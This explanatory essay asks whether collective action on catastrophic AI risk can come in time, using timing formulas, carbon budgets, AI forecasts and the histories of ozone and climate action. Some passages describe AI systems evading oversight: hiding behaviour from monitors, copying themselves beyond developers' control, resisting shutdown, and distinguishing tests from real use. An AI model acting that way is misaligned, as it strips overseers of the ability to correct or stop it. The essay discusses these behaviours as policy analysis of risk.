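# Timing of Collective Action on Long-Horizon Catastrophic Risks from AI

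## What it means to act in time

To act in time on a catastrophic risk, many separate parties must agree on a costly measure and carry it out early enough to prevent a disaster that may be years or decades away. A group of countries can be willing to act and choose the right measure, yet still finish too late. Climate scientists have long studied whether collective action can happen in time. The same question now arises about advanced artificial intelligence (AI), where experts dispute the size of the danger and the technology changes from month to month.

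### Catastrophic AI risk

Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that advanced AI causes very large and lasting harm. People could deliberately cause such harm by using AI to attack computer networks or to develop biological and chemical weapons. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons. The harm could also come from loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible.

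Some researchers think a loss of control would be permanent. Developers can withdraw and repair an ordinary faulty product, but these researchers argue that an AI system could evade every attempt at correction if it could hide its behaviour from its monitors, carry out long plans and copy itself to computers its developers do not run, and if it tended to use those abilities against them. Experts disagree widely about whether this could happen. According to Bengio and colleagues, some regard even human extinction as plausible, while others hold that AI systems will never acquire the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour first. Using evidence from before December 2025, Bengio and colleagues judged that the systems of the time could not cause a loss of control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a later document, mentions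 early signs that highly autonomous, goal-directed systems are an imminent concern.

### A problem between countries and between generations

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* defines a collective action problem as a situation in which every member of a group does better if all of them act than if none does, but conflicts between what members see as their own interests risk leaving everyone worse off. The most common cause is free riding, which means letting others contribute to a benefit that one will share anyway. A would-be free rider reasons that if the others produce the benefit, they will enjoy it without contributing, and if the others don't, a single contribution won't be enough to produce it. Either way, it seems better not to contribute. When most members reason like this, nobody gets the benefit. The problem is worse in larger groups. David Hume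 remarked in the eighteenth century that two neighbours can easily agree to drain a meadow they share, but a thousand cannot.

Parties can contribute by paying for something or by holding back, as when they limit pollution or slow AI development. A country that slows its own AI developers bears all the lost income and military advantage itself, while everyone shares in the lower risk. It may also fall behind a rival. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a study of AI agreements between rival states, says that restraint by one country "leaves it exposed", whereas restraint by both benefits each of them. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, likewise says that each company and each country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

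The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes climate change as a free rider problem among nations, because nations persist through time and all of them end up worse off if none cuts its emissions. The problem between generations is different. Individuals do not persist in the same way, so people who are old and rich today pass most of the harm from their emissions to the young and the unborn without being worse off themselves. Strictly speaking, this is no longer a collective action problem but something worse. Countries can at least bargain, since each has something to gain from the others, but future people have nothing to offer the present and no way to retaliate.

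How much of this applies to AI depends on when a catastrophe would happen. If it were ten years away, most of the people who made sacrifices to prevent it would be protecting themselves, and the conflict between generations would shrink. If it were sixty years away, the problem would be much more like climate change. In either case, an irreversible loss would harm everyone born afterwards, so even a generation that looked carefully after its own interests would take only part of the harm into account.

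### The timing condition

Response time is the time between the first credible warning and the day the danger decreases. It has four stages. Enough of the people with power to act must first accept the warning (recognition), then settle who will do what (agreement). Officials and companies must then write rules, hire inspectors and build equipment (implementation). Finally, the measure needs time to work, because the physical or technical system it acts on does not change at once.

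The point of no return is the moment after which no available action can prevent the catastrophe. An action counts here from the day it takes effect, so prevention requires that

recognition + agreement + implementation + time to effect < time to the point of no return

with both sides counted from the first credible warning.

In a hypothetical case, governments need three years to accept a warning, four to negotiate an agreement and two to implement it, and the measure takes another five years to reduce the danger. The full response takes 3 + 4 + 2 + 5 = 14 years. If the point of no return comes 12 years after the warning, the response is two years late, even if nobody was idle. When the governments sign the agreement in year seven, they have five years left and need seven, but observers could not tell this from the signing alone. Had the same process begun two years before the warning,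 it would have finished just as the point of no return arrived.

*Climate tipping points*, by Lenton, Rockström and colleagues, defines urgency as τ/T, where τ is the reaction time to an alert and T is the time left in which intervention can still avoid a bad outcome. If the ratio exceeds 1, they write, "we have lost control". In the invented case it is 14/12, or about 1.17. They define the degree of emergency as urgency multiplied by risk, which is the probability of the event times the damage it would do. The same danger is therefore less of an emergency when there is more time left to avoid it. A tipping point is a threshold past which a change keeps itself going. For the climate, they put the reaction time at 30 years at best, the time needed to reach net zero emissions, and suspect that the time left to prevent tipping may already have shrunk towards zero. *Global Tipping Points* (2023),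 an assessment of such thresholds, likewise warns that the world may trigger some of them while it is still carrying out an emergency response.

These formulas treat both quantities as known, but in practice neither is. *From trends to optimized forecasts* (Du Plessis, Volodina and colleagues, 2026) divides the response into a delay for deciding and a delay for acting, and compares these with the lead time between a warning and the start of tipping. Forecasters can usually only place that start within a window, so they can estimate only the odds that a response will arrive in time. A faster response still improves those odds. If the point of no return is equally likely to come at any time between 8 and 20 years after the warning, a 14-year response has a 50% chance of arriving in time, and an 11-year response has a 75% chance.

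*Target atmospheric CO2* (2008) distinguishes between a tipping level and a point of no return for the climate. The tipping level is the amount of warming influence that will produce a given consequence if it lasts long enough. The point of no return is the state beyond which the consequence is inevitable even if that influence falls again. Because ice sheets and oceans respond slowly, the world can exceed a tipping level for a while and still avoid the consequence. With AI, the corresponding gap would run from the day a system became able to escape control to the day people could no longer shut it down, and no similar physical delay would lengthen it.

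### Three ways to meet it

A response that would come too late could arrive in time if it began earlier, moved faster, or had a later deadline. In the hypothetical example, any one of these changes would be enough.

| Case | Response time (years) | Time to the point of no return (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3 + 4 + 2 + 5 = 14 | 12 |
| Warning accepted as credible three years earlier | 3 + 4 + 2 + 5 = 14 | 15 |
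| Faster agreement and implementation | 3 + 2 + 1 + 5 = 11 | 12 |
| Deadline pushed back | 3 + 4 + 2 + 5 = 14 | 15 |

Acting earlier requires either better monitoring or a willingness to act on weaker evidence, and acting on weaker evidence carries risks. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers who move early may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) adds that if regulators overestimate the danger of losing control, they may neglect harms that are more immediate and easier to measure. The timing condition sets the latest date at which a response could still work, but it does not determine whether an earlier response would be better.

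Governments can shorten a later step by doing part of its work in advance. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) lists such tasks, including research on devices that verify where advanced AI chips are and what sort of computation they run. If these devices exist when negotiators finish, inspectors can start sooner. The devices may also speed up the negotiation, since a government signs more readily when it can check that the others are complying.

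Pacing is an attempt to move the deadline by deliberately slowing the arrival of more capable AI so that safety work and oversight can keep up. *Pacing the Frontier* describes it as an "option to buy time". But a slowdown is itself a collective measure that takes time to put into effect. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that the parties would need verification to be sure that everyone was complying, and the signatories of the 2026 statement say that the world today lacks the tools to pace development across the whole frontier.

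Slowing AI development delays the point of no return more if the slowdown starts earlier. Suppose the same negotiations in the invented case also produce an agreement to halve the speed of development from year nine. The three years' worth of progress left before the point of no return would then take six years. This would move the deadline from year 12 to year 15, so the 14-year response would finish with a year to spare. If the slowdown began in year 11, only one year's worth of progress would be left, and it would take two years. The deadline would then move only to year 13, a year before the response is complete.

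### Timely and sufficient

A measure is timely if it takes effect before the point of no return, and sufficient if it is strong enough and applies widely enough to bring the risk down to a stated level. A measure can be one without the other. The Vienna Convention, the first ozone treaty, was early but weak, because it imposed no binding limits on ozone-depleting emissions (*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, 2026). Ending all greenhouse gas emissions tomorrow would be a strong measure, but it may be too late to save the ice of the Amundsen Sea region in West Antarctica, which Lenton and colleagues think may already be in irreversible retreat. It would still be worth doing, because less warming means slower sea level rise and more time for coastal cities to adapt. A measure is called "too late" here if it can't prevent the event, even if it would still do a great deal of good.

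A stronger measure can start later and still be in time. *The point of no return for climate action* (Aengenheyster, Feng and colleagues, 2018) gives the last year in which the world could begin serious emission cuts and still have a 67 per cent chance of keeping warming in 2100 below 2 degrees. These dates mark the start of action and already allow for the time it takes to have an effect. If the share of renewable energy rises by 2 per cent a year, the last year is 2035. If it rises by 5 per cent a year, the last year is 2045. A programme that begins in 2040 is therefore in time only at the faster rate. Removing carbon dioxide from the air on a large scale late in the century moves the date for the slower rate from 2035 to 2042. The deadline depends as much on the level of risk one accepts. If the chance of missing the target must be only 5 per cent, the last year at the slower rate is 2022.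 A claim that a measure is timely is therefore incomplete unless it states how strong the measure is and what chance of failure is acceptable.

### A long horizon and a long response

Whether action comes in time depends on how far away the harm is and how long the response takes. People tend to conflate the two because climate change has involved both a distant harm and a slow response, but they vary independently. If a danger is fifty years away and takes ten years to deal with, there are decades for study. If the same danger is only five years away, it is already too late to prevent when the first warning comes, unless someone speeds up the response or delays the harm.

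Catastrophic risks from AI may arrive soon and still take a long time to address. Forecasts of AI progress differ widely, but several steps in the response look slow under any of them. Recognition is slow because evidence about risks takes time to gather. Bengio and colleagues also report that AI models have become better at telling tests from real use, so evaluators may miss a dangerous ability. Agreement has to wait until rivals can trust or check one another. Action on AI might take effect faster than action on climate change, because halting a training run works the same day, whereas carbon dioxide stays in the air long after emissions stop. But once developers release an open-weight model, whose internal parameters anyone can download, they cannot recall it.

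Climate change is the usual comparison because it is also a danger that many countries create together and whose worst effects arrive after the decisions that cause them. *How Can We Avert Dangerous Climate Change?* (2007) puts the climate's response time to greenhouse gases at decades to centuries, which is long enough to hide the consequences from the people responsible but still allows severe damage within this century. Climate change also has a long record of warnings, negotiations and measured results, and *An Anthology of Global Risk* (Beard and Hobson, 2024) includes a chapter on its lessons for researchers who study threats to human survival.

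## Estimating the deadline: carbon budgets and AI forecasts

Applying the timing condition requires an estimate of how much time is left. Climate scientists can base theirs on a physical quantity, the total carbon dioxide (CO2) people have emitted. AI researchers have no equivalent and rely on forecasts of what AI systems will be able to do.

### The carbon budget

Warming depends mainly on the total CO2 people have emitted, and much less on when they emitted it. Part of each tonne stays in the air for centuries, so emissions accumulate. As the concentration rises, an extra tonne in the air traps slightly less heat, but the land and oceans also absorb a smaller share of new emissions. These and other effects roughly cancel, which makes warming almost proportional to cumulative emissions. *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Forster, Walsh and colleagues, 2026) uses a median estimate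 of 0.45 degrees Celsius of warming per 1,000 billion tonnes of CO2.

A limit on temperature therefore implies a limit on total emissions. The remaining carbon budget is the amount of CO2 that people can still emit while keeping a given chance of staying below a given temperature. To calculate it for 1.5 degrees, Forster and colleagues start with human-caused warming in 2016–2025, which averaged 1.24 degrees above the 1850–1900 level. They set aside 0.10 degrees for future warming from causes other than CO2. That leaves 0.16 degrees, equivalent to about 360 billion tonnes of CO2. They subtract 213 billion tonnes for emissions between the middle and end of that decade, and 7 billion for feedbacks such as thawing permafrost. These rounded figures give about 140 billion tonnes. The published budget is 130 billion tonnes from the start of 2026, for a 50% chance of staying below the limit.

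A newer estimate came out in November 2026. The Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* puts the remaining budget for 1.5 degrees at 150 billion tonnes and this year's emissions at 43.3 billion. According to Portfolio's *Megtorpanó kibocsátás, gyorsuló melegedés* (2026), the budget runs from the start of 2027 and again corresponds to a 50% chance. Dividing one number by the other gives

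150 ÷ 43.3 ≈ 3.5 years,

so at the current rate the budget would run out around the middle of 2030. The choice of year for the divisor matters little. Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026) attributes the whole of this year's increase to land use, particularly peat fires and forest damage in south-east Asia. Without that increase, emissions would have been about 42.6 billion tonnes and the answer would still be 3.5 years.

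The division assumes that emissions stay level and then drop to zero all at once. If they fell in a straight line instead, the same budget would last twice as long. The table applies both assumptions to the budgets that Portfolio reports for three temperature limits.

| Limit | Budget from start of 2027 (billion tonnes) | Years at current emissions | Year of zero emissions on a straight-line decline |
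|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 degrees | 150 | 3.5 | 2033 |
| 1.7 degrees | 510 | 11.8 | 2050 |
| 2 degrees | 1,035 | 23.9 | 2074 |

Lenton and colleagues estimate that reaching net zero would take 30 years at best, which is too long for the first two limits but short enough for the third. Governments may not be using that time, however. Portfolio cites a United Nations estimate that present policies give only a 6% chance of staying below 2 degrees this century.

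### How firm the climate date is

The date depends on how much risk of failure one accepts. Climate Change Tracker's *Current Remaining Carbon Budget and Trajectory* (2026) uses estimates from Forster and colleagues to project that the 130 billion tonnes will run out in 2029. For an 83% chance of staying below 1.5 degrees, the budget was 30 billion tonnes, which would run out during 2026.

These probabilities leave out much of the uncertainty because they cover only how strongly temperature responds to CO2. Forster and colleagues say the budget could be around 200 billion tonnes higher or lower depending on how far the world cuts other emissions, such as methane. That is more than the entire budget for 1.5 degrees and equals between four and five years of current emissions.

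The estimates also change as scientists revise their data. In its previous edition, the Global Carbon Project gave a budget of 170 billion tonnes from January 2026. The world then emitted 43.3 billion tonnes in a year, but the project's next estimate was only 20 billion lower. Forster and colleagues' estimate did not fall at all after 2025, although the world emitted about 42 billion tonnes that year. According to Climate Change Tracker, human-caused warming had risen less than expected, which offset most of the year's emissions. The estimated budget can therefore stay the same for a year even if nobody cuts emissions, but this does not mean that the year's emissions did no harm.

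Scientists can check the date by projecting temperature directly. Forster and colleagues put human-caused warming at 1.37 degrees in 2025, rising by 0.27 degrees per decade. At that rate, the remaining 0.13 degrees would take almost five years, so warming would reach 1.5 degrees around 2030. Portfolio reports on a University of Kansas study that finds a faster rate of 0.40 degrees per decade and projects the crossing for 2028, with a range from 2026 to 2031. The two methods agree to within a few years, but AI forecasters have no similar way to check their dates.

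However, governments chose the 1.5-degree limit, and crossing it is not a point of no return. The dates of the real thresholds are much less certain. *Exceeding 1.5°C global warming could trigger multiple climate tipping points* (Armstrong McKay et al., 2022) puts the threshold for the collapse of the Greenland ice sheet at about 1.5 degrees, with a range from 0.8 to 3 degrees. The world passed the lower end of that range years ago and, at 0.27 degrees of warming per decade, would reach the upper end around 2085. Even with good measurements of emissions and temperature, the date of crossing this threshold is therefore uncertain by decades.

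### Forecasts in place of a budget

Researchers can measure the computing power used to build an AI system, but nobody knows how much would produce a system that people could not control. Better algorithms also keep changing what a given amount of computing power can do. Forecasters therefore try to predict when AI will reach some level of ability, and their predictions depend heavily on which level they choose.

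*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023. Their combined answers gave a 10% chance by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2047, that unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. When the question was instead when machines could be built to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people, the 50% date was 2116. These dates are 69 years apart even though occupations consist of tasks, so the two questions describe nearly the same achievement. The answers to both questions assume that science continues without major disruption, so they are not forecasts of what would happen if governments slowed AI development.

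Forecasts of the same event can also change quickly. In the same group's survey a year earlier, the 50% date for machines that could do every task was 2060, so the date moved 13 years closer in one year. Some forecasts have moved later instead. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI systems take over AI research during 2027 and soon far surpass human abilities. That November, Kokotajlo said that progress had been somewhat slower than in the scenario and that he now expected around 2030, with a lot of uncertainty.

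One method behind *AI 2027* extrapolates task horizons, a measure developed by the research organisation METR. A system's 50% horizon is the length of task it completes successfully half of the time, with length measured by how long a skilled person would need. If the horizon doubles at a steady rate, forecasters can calculate when it will reach any given length. Going from one working day to one working year takes about eight doublings, which would take four years and eight months if the horizon doubled every seven months, or two years and eight months if it doubled every four.

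This calculation is easy to do but depends on inputs that are hard to defend. Forecasters have to decide what horizon would be enough to automate AI research, and no experiment has established this. A system that fails half its tasks may still need constant supervision. The test tasks also come mostly from software work with clear goals and automatic scoring, whereas a year-long research project has vague aims and involves working with other people. Once a system succeeds at most of the longest test tasks, testers can no longer tell how much longer its horizon is.

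These forecasts estimate when a system will be able to do every task, but the deadline that matters is when people lose the ability to stop it, and the two dates may differ. The deadline could come later if developers kept control of very capable systems, or earlier if a system that was still worse than people at many tasks could copy itself widely and resist being shut down. Anyone who uses a capability forecast as a deadline is making an assumption about how far apart the two dates are.

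### What the spread implies for a ten-year response

Suppose that the point of no return coincides with the arrival of machines that can do every task, and that a response beginning at the end of 2026 needs ten years. It would be ready at the end of 2036. The 2023 survey gave a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. If the probability rises evenly between those dates, the share that falls before the response is ready is

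10% + (9 ÷ 20) × 40% = 28%.

On these figures, a ten-year response would be late more than a quarter of the time, even though it would finish more than a decade before the median date of 2047. A five-year response would be late 18% of the time.

Some of that 28% covers years that are nearly over. If 2027 ends without such machines, the first 10% no longer applies, and the remaining chance of being late would be 18 out of 90, or 20%. This correction accounts only for the passage of time. The researchers answered in 2023, and the AI progress they have seen since could easily have changed their estimates by more than this.

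The result also depends on how the probability is spread. If the event is equally likely at any time from the start of 2028 to the end of 2050, nine of those 23 years pass before the response is ready, so the chance of being late is 39%. These figures are the chance that a response of a given length would miss its deadline if the event did set one. They are not good estimates of the danger, because the event might not lead to a catastrophe at all. A government that plans around the middle of the range accepts a substantial chance of finishing too late. Whether it should act now or wait for better forecasts is a separate question.

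### Do declared deadlines backfire?

In October 2018 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, concluded that warming was likely to reach 1.5°C between 2030 and 2052 if it continued at its current rate. Newspapers turned the early end of that range into "12 years" to avoid catastrophe. *Why setting a climate deadline is dangerous* (Asayama, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019) traces how this happened. Governments had agreed in 1992 to prevent "dangerous" interference with the climate. Scientists and officials expressed the danger as a temperature, then as a carbon budget, and finally as the time until the budget ran out. The time limit was the easiest to understand, but it made a gradual process look sudden.

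Asayama and colleagues argue that people under pressure from a deadline may look for ways to extend it. Policymakers could redefine the target so that a temporary overshoot does not count as failure. They could also turn to solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight but leave the CO2 in the air. Unless later generations removed carbon on a large scale, the deadline would have to be extended indefinitely.

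They also worry that talk of an emergency could help a government justify authoritarian rules, and that a policy that meets the numerical targets might win approval even if it is unjust. If the deadline passes without a visible disaster, they fear, the public may stop believing climate scientists. For these reasons, they want the IPCC to challenge the 12-year deadline openly.

One earlier deadline has already passed. Legal Planet's *The Danger of Climate Change Deadlines* (2020) recalls a 2017 essay in which seven prominent figures in climate policy gave the world three years, warning that the Paris Agreement's temperature goals would become almost unattainable if emissions kept rising or even stayed level after 2020. No sudden disaster came in 2020, and Asayama and colleagues worry about deadlines that pass this way. But the warning has held up quite well for the 1.5-degree goal. Emissions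 did not fall, and Carbon Brief's *DeBriefed 23 October 2026* (2026) now describes a temporary breach of that limit as "inevitable". The deadline was a reasonable statement about when an option would close, and it misled only those who expected an immediate disaster.

Wagner (2019), in *Do We Really Have Only 12 Years to Avoid Climate Disaster?*, calls the 12-year deadline "both entirely wrong, and oh so right". The case for keeping some kind of date is that nobody can schedule a long response without one. If a measure takes ten years and must work by 2040, it must begin by 2030, and a government that has made no progress by 2032 is visibly late. If the goal is only to act "soon", no year of delay counts as a failure. Asayama and colleagues themselves accept that a deadline can focus attention and that the 12-year deadline may have helped the youth climate movement grow.

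Their objections apply mainly to a single date presented as the point after which action is too late. A planner can instead publish a range of dates, state the chance of failure at each end and plan backward from the early end. A range is harder to campaign on, and it will not stop politicians from redefining a target. But planners who publish one are less likely to be discredited if their estimate turns out wrong, because they stated the chance of that in advance.

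### Dated AI scenarios

*AI 2027* can be misunderstood in the same way. It presents its scenario as one possible course of events, and several of its writers already expected the main developments later than 2027 when it was published. But the title names a single year. If that year ends without AI systems taking over AI research, people who remember only the title may conclude that the danger was imaginary, although a delay of a few years would barely change what governments need to do.

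A false alarm could be more damaging for AI than for climate change. After a climate deadline passes, anyone can still check that CO2 and temperatures are rising. There is no agreed measure of how close the world came to a predicted AI event, so once the date passes, a sceptic can say the event was never going to happen and a believer can say it is a year away.

Asayama and colleagues object to the image of a cliff because most climate damage is likely to be slow and intermittent. Their objection is weaker for AI, since an irreversible loss of control would be much more like a cliff, if it happened. Extending the deadline also differs, because solar geoengineering would leave the cause of climate change in place, whereas pacing AI development would delay the dangerous capability itself. If developers and governments did nothing useful with the delay, however, it would merely postpone the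 danger.

Predicting a near date can speed up a race between rival countries. A government that expects a decisive AI system in 2027 may slow its companies down, or it may tell them to hurry so that another country does not build it first. If a scenario does persuade governments to slow development, its date will be wrong because they acted on it, but critics may still count it as a failed prediction. Forecasters can reduce this problem by stating what they assume about government action and giving a separate date for the case in which governments slow development.

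## How long ozone and climate action took, and how far AI resembles them

Judging whether a response will come in time requires some idea of how long responses take. Ozone depletion and climate change are useful cases because in both, a scientific warning about a slow global danger led to negotiations among nearly all countries. Governments took about 26 years to turn ozone depletion around. They have worked on climate change for 47 years, and the danger is still growing.

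### Ozone

The ozone layer absorbs ultraviolet light that would otherwise harm people, animals and plants. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators and aerosol sprays, could destroy this layer. As NASA's *Ozone Hole Reaches Its 2026 Maximum* (2026) explains, CFCs circulate near the ground for decades without reacting with other chemicals. When they drift high enough, ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine, which destroys ozone repeatedly.

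This warning was deduced from chemistry, and governments took 11 years to adopt even a weak treaty, the Vienna Convention of March 1985, which set no limits. Two months later, scientists from the British Antarctic Survey reported that the ozone above their Antarctic station was thinning dramatically every spring. The damage had grown while governments deliberated. Before 1979, scientists had never recorded an ozone level below 220 Dobson units. According to NASA, the lowest Antarctic reading was 194 units in 1979 and 124 in 1985.

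Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, and the World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* notes that every country has since ratified it. The treaty encouraged countries to join by making it costly to stay outside. The original version required industrial countries only to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the 1990s, but the parties tightened it several times from 1990 onward. The Week's *What healing of the ozone layer means for climate crisis* reports that countries have phased out almost 99% of ozone-depleting substances since the protocol came into force in 1989.

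As the treaty phased out CFCs, manufacturers replaced many of them with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not destroy ozone but do trap heat. The 2016 Kigali Amendment to the treaty phases down HFCs. WMO counts 164 ratifications and expects the amendment to avoid up to 0.5 degrees Celsius of warming by the end of the century.

The atmosphere has responded slowly. Concentrations of ozone-depleting substances peaked around 2000, and over the Antarctic they have since fallen only about a third of the way back to their level before the ozone hole. In a 2022 assessment, WMO projected that if policies stayed the same, ozone would return to its 1980 level by 2040 over most of the world, by 2045 over the Arctic and by about 2066 over the Antarctic. The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) now puts the Antarctic recovery in the 2070s. The full version of the next assessment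 is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

Part of the remaining delay comes from the treaty. It exempts ozone-depleting substances that factories use as raw material for other chemicals, because negotiators assumed that only 0.5% would escape. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) find in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* that emissions from these uses are delaying the recovery.

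### Climate change

The climate chronology has no equally clear beginning. The spring 2023 Second Thoughts essay *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change* says people began to recognise a potentially serious problem in the 1950s. A reasonable date for the first credible warning is 1979, when a US National Academy of Sciences panel led by the meteorologist Jule Charney estimated that doubling the CO2 in the air would warm the planet by about 3 degrees. Counting from the 1950s instead would add more than twenty years to the response time.

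In 1988 governments set up the IPCC to assess the science. In 1992 they adopted the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC). Like the Vienna Convention, it recognized the danger but set no binding limits on emissions. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding limits, but only for industrial countries. It did not come into force until 2005, and the United States never ratified it. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, nearly every country submits a plan to limit its emissions, but each decides how much to promise.

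Greenhouse gas emissions have not yet clearly begun to fall. Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026), which summarises the latest Emissions Gap Report from the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), puts total emissions in 2025 at the equivalent of 58.4 billion tonnes of CO2. That is slightly less than in 2024, but the difference is too small and uncertain to show a decline. Growth has slowed, from an average of 1.7% a year between 1990 and 2015 to 0.8% a year since 2016. The planet keeps warming even when emissions stop growing.

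Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026) reports UNEP's projection that present policies would lead to 2.8 degrees of warming by 2100. Warming would be 2.6 degrees if countries carried out their latest pledges in full and then made similar efforts, and about 2.1 degrees if they also met their net-zero targets. The path with the lowest overshoot of 1.5 degrees requires emissions to fall by 45% between 2025 and 2035, but the pledges would cut them by only 11 to 15%.

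Progress can also reverse. NDTV's *World On Track For 2.6 Degrees Celsius Warming This Century* (2026) reports that UNEP's outlook is worse than last year's, partly because the United States formally left the Paris Agreement and partly because scientists revised past emissions upward.

### The stages side by side

The table divides both histories into the stages of the timing condition. Recognition ends when governments adopt a framework convention, and agreement ends when they adopt the treaty that calls for most of the relevant countries to act. Implementation for ozone ends in 1992, the year the phase-out began to take effect according to a NOAA–NASA report quoted in Axios' *Ozone layer on track for full recovery after UN treaty "success story"* (2025). The danger begins to decrease when the harmful substances in the air pass their peak.

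| Stage | Ozone | Years | Climate change | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | 1974 warning to 1985 Vienna Convention | 11 | 1979 Charney report to 1992 UNFCCC | 13 |
| Agreement | 1985 to 1987 Montreal Protocol | 2 | 1992 to 2015 Paris Agreement | 23 |
| Implementation | 1987 to 1992 | 5 | 2015 to 2026, unfinished | 11 so far |
| Time to effect | 1992 to about 2000 | 8 | Not yet begun | – |
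| Total | | 26 | | 47 so far |

Recognition was the longest stage for ozone, and agreement has been the longest for climate change. These results depend partly on how the stages are defined. If Kyoto counts as the climate agreement, the agreement stage shrinks to 5 years and implementation grows to 29. If the ozone response ends only when the Antarctic layer returns to its 1980 level, the physical stage lasts 74 years and is by far the longest. For climate change, temperatures keep rising until about the middle of the century even on UNEP's lowest-overshoot path, more than 70 years after Charney's report.

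Recognizing the problem took almost equally long in the two cases, so slower acceptance of the science cannot explain why climate action lags so far behind. It fell behind after the problem was recognized. Ozone negotiators could ask manufacturers to replace one family of chemicals, but climate negotiators were asking countries to rebuild their power stations, transport, heating and farming when most of the alternatives were expensive or did not exist.

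### What late action still achieved

Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol after the ozone hole had formed, and climate action has come too late to avoid exceeding 1.5°C of warming. Both responses still prevented a great deal of harm.

In 2009 the NASA scientist Paul Newman and colleagues published a simulation of a world without the Montreal Protocol, where production of ozone-depleting substances kept growing by 3% a year. By 2065 in the simulation, the planet had lost about two thirds of the ozone it had in 1980, and skin-burning ultraviolet radiation had more than doubled in the northern mid-latitudes in summer.

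NOAA (2026), the US agency that monitors the oceans and atmosphere, reports that this year's ozone hole was the seventh largest in 48 years, averaging 9.6 million square miles over the peak season. Newman calculates that it could have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger, or roughly a tenth to a fifth, if the harmful chemicals were still at their 2000 level. This benefit from the treaty is much smaller than in the 2009 simulation because it compares today's air with the peak of pollution, not with a world in which pollution kept growing.

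No similarly clean estimate exists for climate policy, but projected warming has fallen. Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, reports that the world was heading for about 4 degrees of warming when governments signed the Paris Agreement. Under present policies it is heading for 2.8 degrees, about 1.2 degrees less. e-mc2.gr's *New UN Report Warns of Lagging Climate Action* gives a starting point of "as much as" 5 degrees, but that was the top of a range, so using it would exaggerate the improvement.

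Climate policy deserves only part of the credit for those 1.2 degrees. Balkan Green Energy News' *By the end of the century, the planet will be 2.8°C warmer* (2025) reports that UNEP gives the Paris Agreement a key role in lowering the projections. In a summary reprinted in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), UNEP says there is evidence that climate policies reduce emissions, and also that solar and wind power have spread faster than even the most optimistic forecasts, while fossil fuels have grown more slowly than forecasters predicted ten years ago. Subsidies and mandates helped make solar panels cheap, but engineers would probably have improved them anyway, and these figures don't separate the two effects.

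Mail & Guardian cites UNEP's estimate that five more years of CO2 emissions at the present level would add about 200 billion tonnes and raise peak warming by about 0.1 degrees. At that rate, present emissions would produce 1.2 degrees of warming in roughly 60 years.

Late action on ozone loss and warming was so valuable because the damage they cause increases gradually. After missing a limit of 1.5 degrees, governments can still try to stop warming at 1.7. Much of the harm that AI might do would also increase gradually. As Second Thoughts observes, more capable systems may bring more spam, crime and job losses, but the point at which AI could break free of human control would be an exception, and nobody knows where it lies. Measures to prevent an irreversible loss of control would have to take effect before it happened.

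### What the same pace would mean for AI

In spring 2023, an open letter on AI called for a six-month pause, and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton left Google to speak about the dangers. If these were the first widely credible warnings, a response as fast as the one to ozone would begin to reduce the danger 26 years later, in 2049. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that can do every task was 2047. If the arrival of such machines marked the point of no return, a response that began to work in 2049 would probably be too late.

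AI does not have to wait for chemicals to leave the atmosphere. Without that stage, the ozone response took 18 years, which for AI would mean 2041. Spreading the survey's probability evenly between 2027 and 2047, as in the earlier calculation of a ten-year response, gives

10% + (14 ÷ 20) × 40% = 38%

as the chance of being late. The climate response took 36 years to get from the first warning to the Paris Agreement. At that pace, governments would not sign a comparable AI agreement until 2059.

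These dates depend on when the count starts. People who count from the warnings researchers gave long before 2023 would say that part of the time has already passed, while those who think there is still no credible evidence of a danger would say that the count has not begun.

### Lessons from the climate movement

Several writers think AI policy should learn from climate policy. Second Thoughts advises advocates to play a long game, first building organisations and relationships with politicians, then using them when workable technical measures appear. Climate advocates could not have won clean energy mandates in 1975, when solar panels cost about 400 times as much as they did when the essay appeared. Similarly, lawmakers could require companies to watermark AI-generated content only if a robust watermark existed. This advice makes sense if the worst risks are decades away, as the essay supposed.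 If they are five years away, a gradual change in public opinion would come too late, although purpose-built organisations would still speed up implementation.

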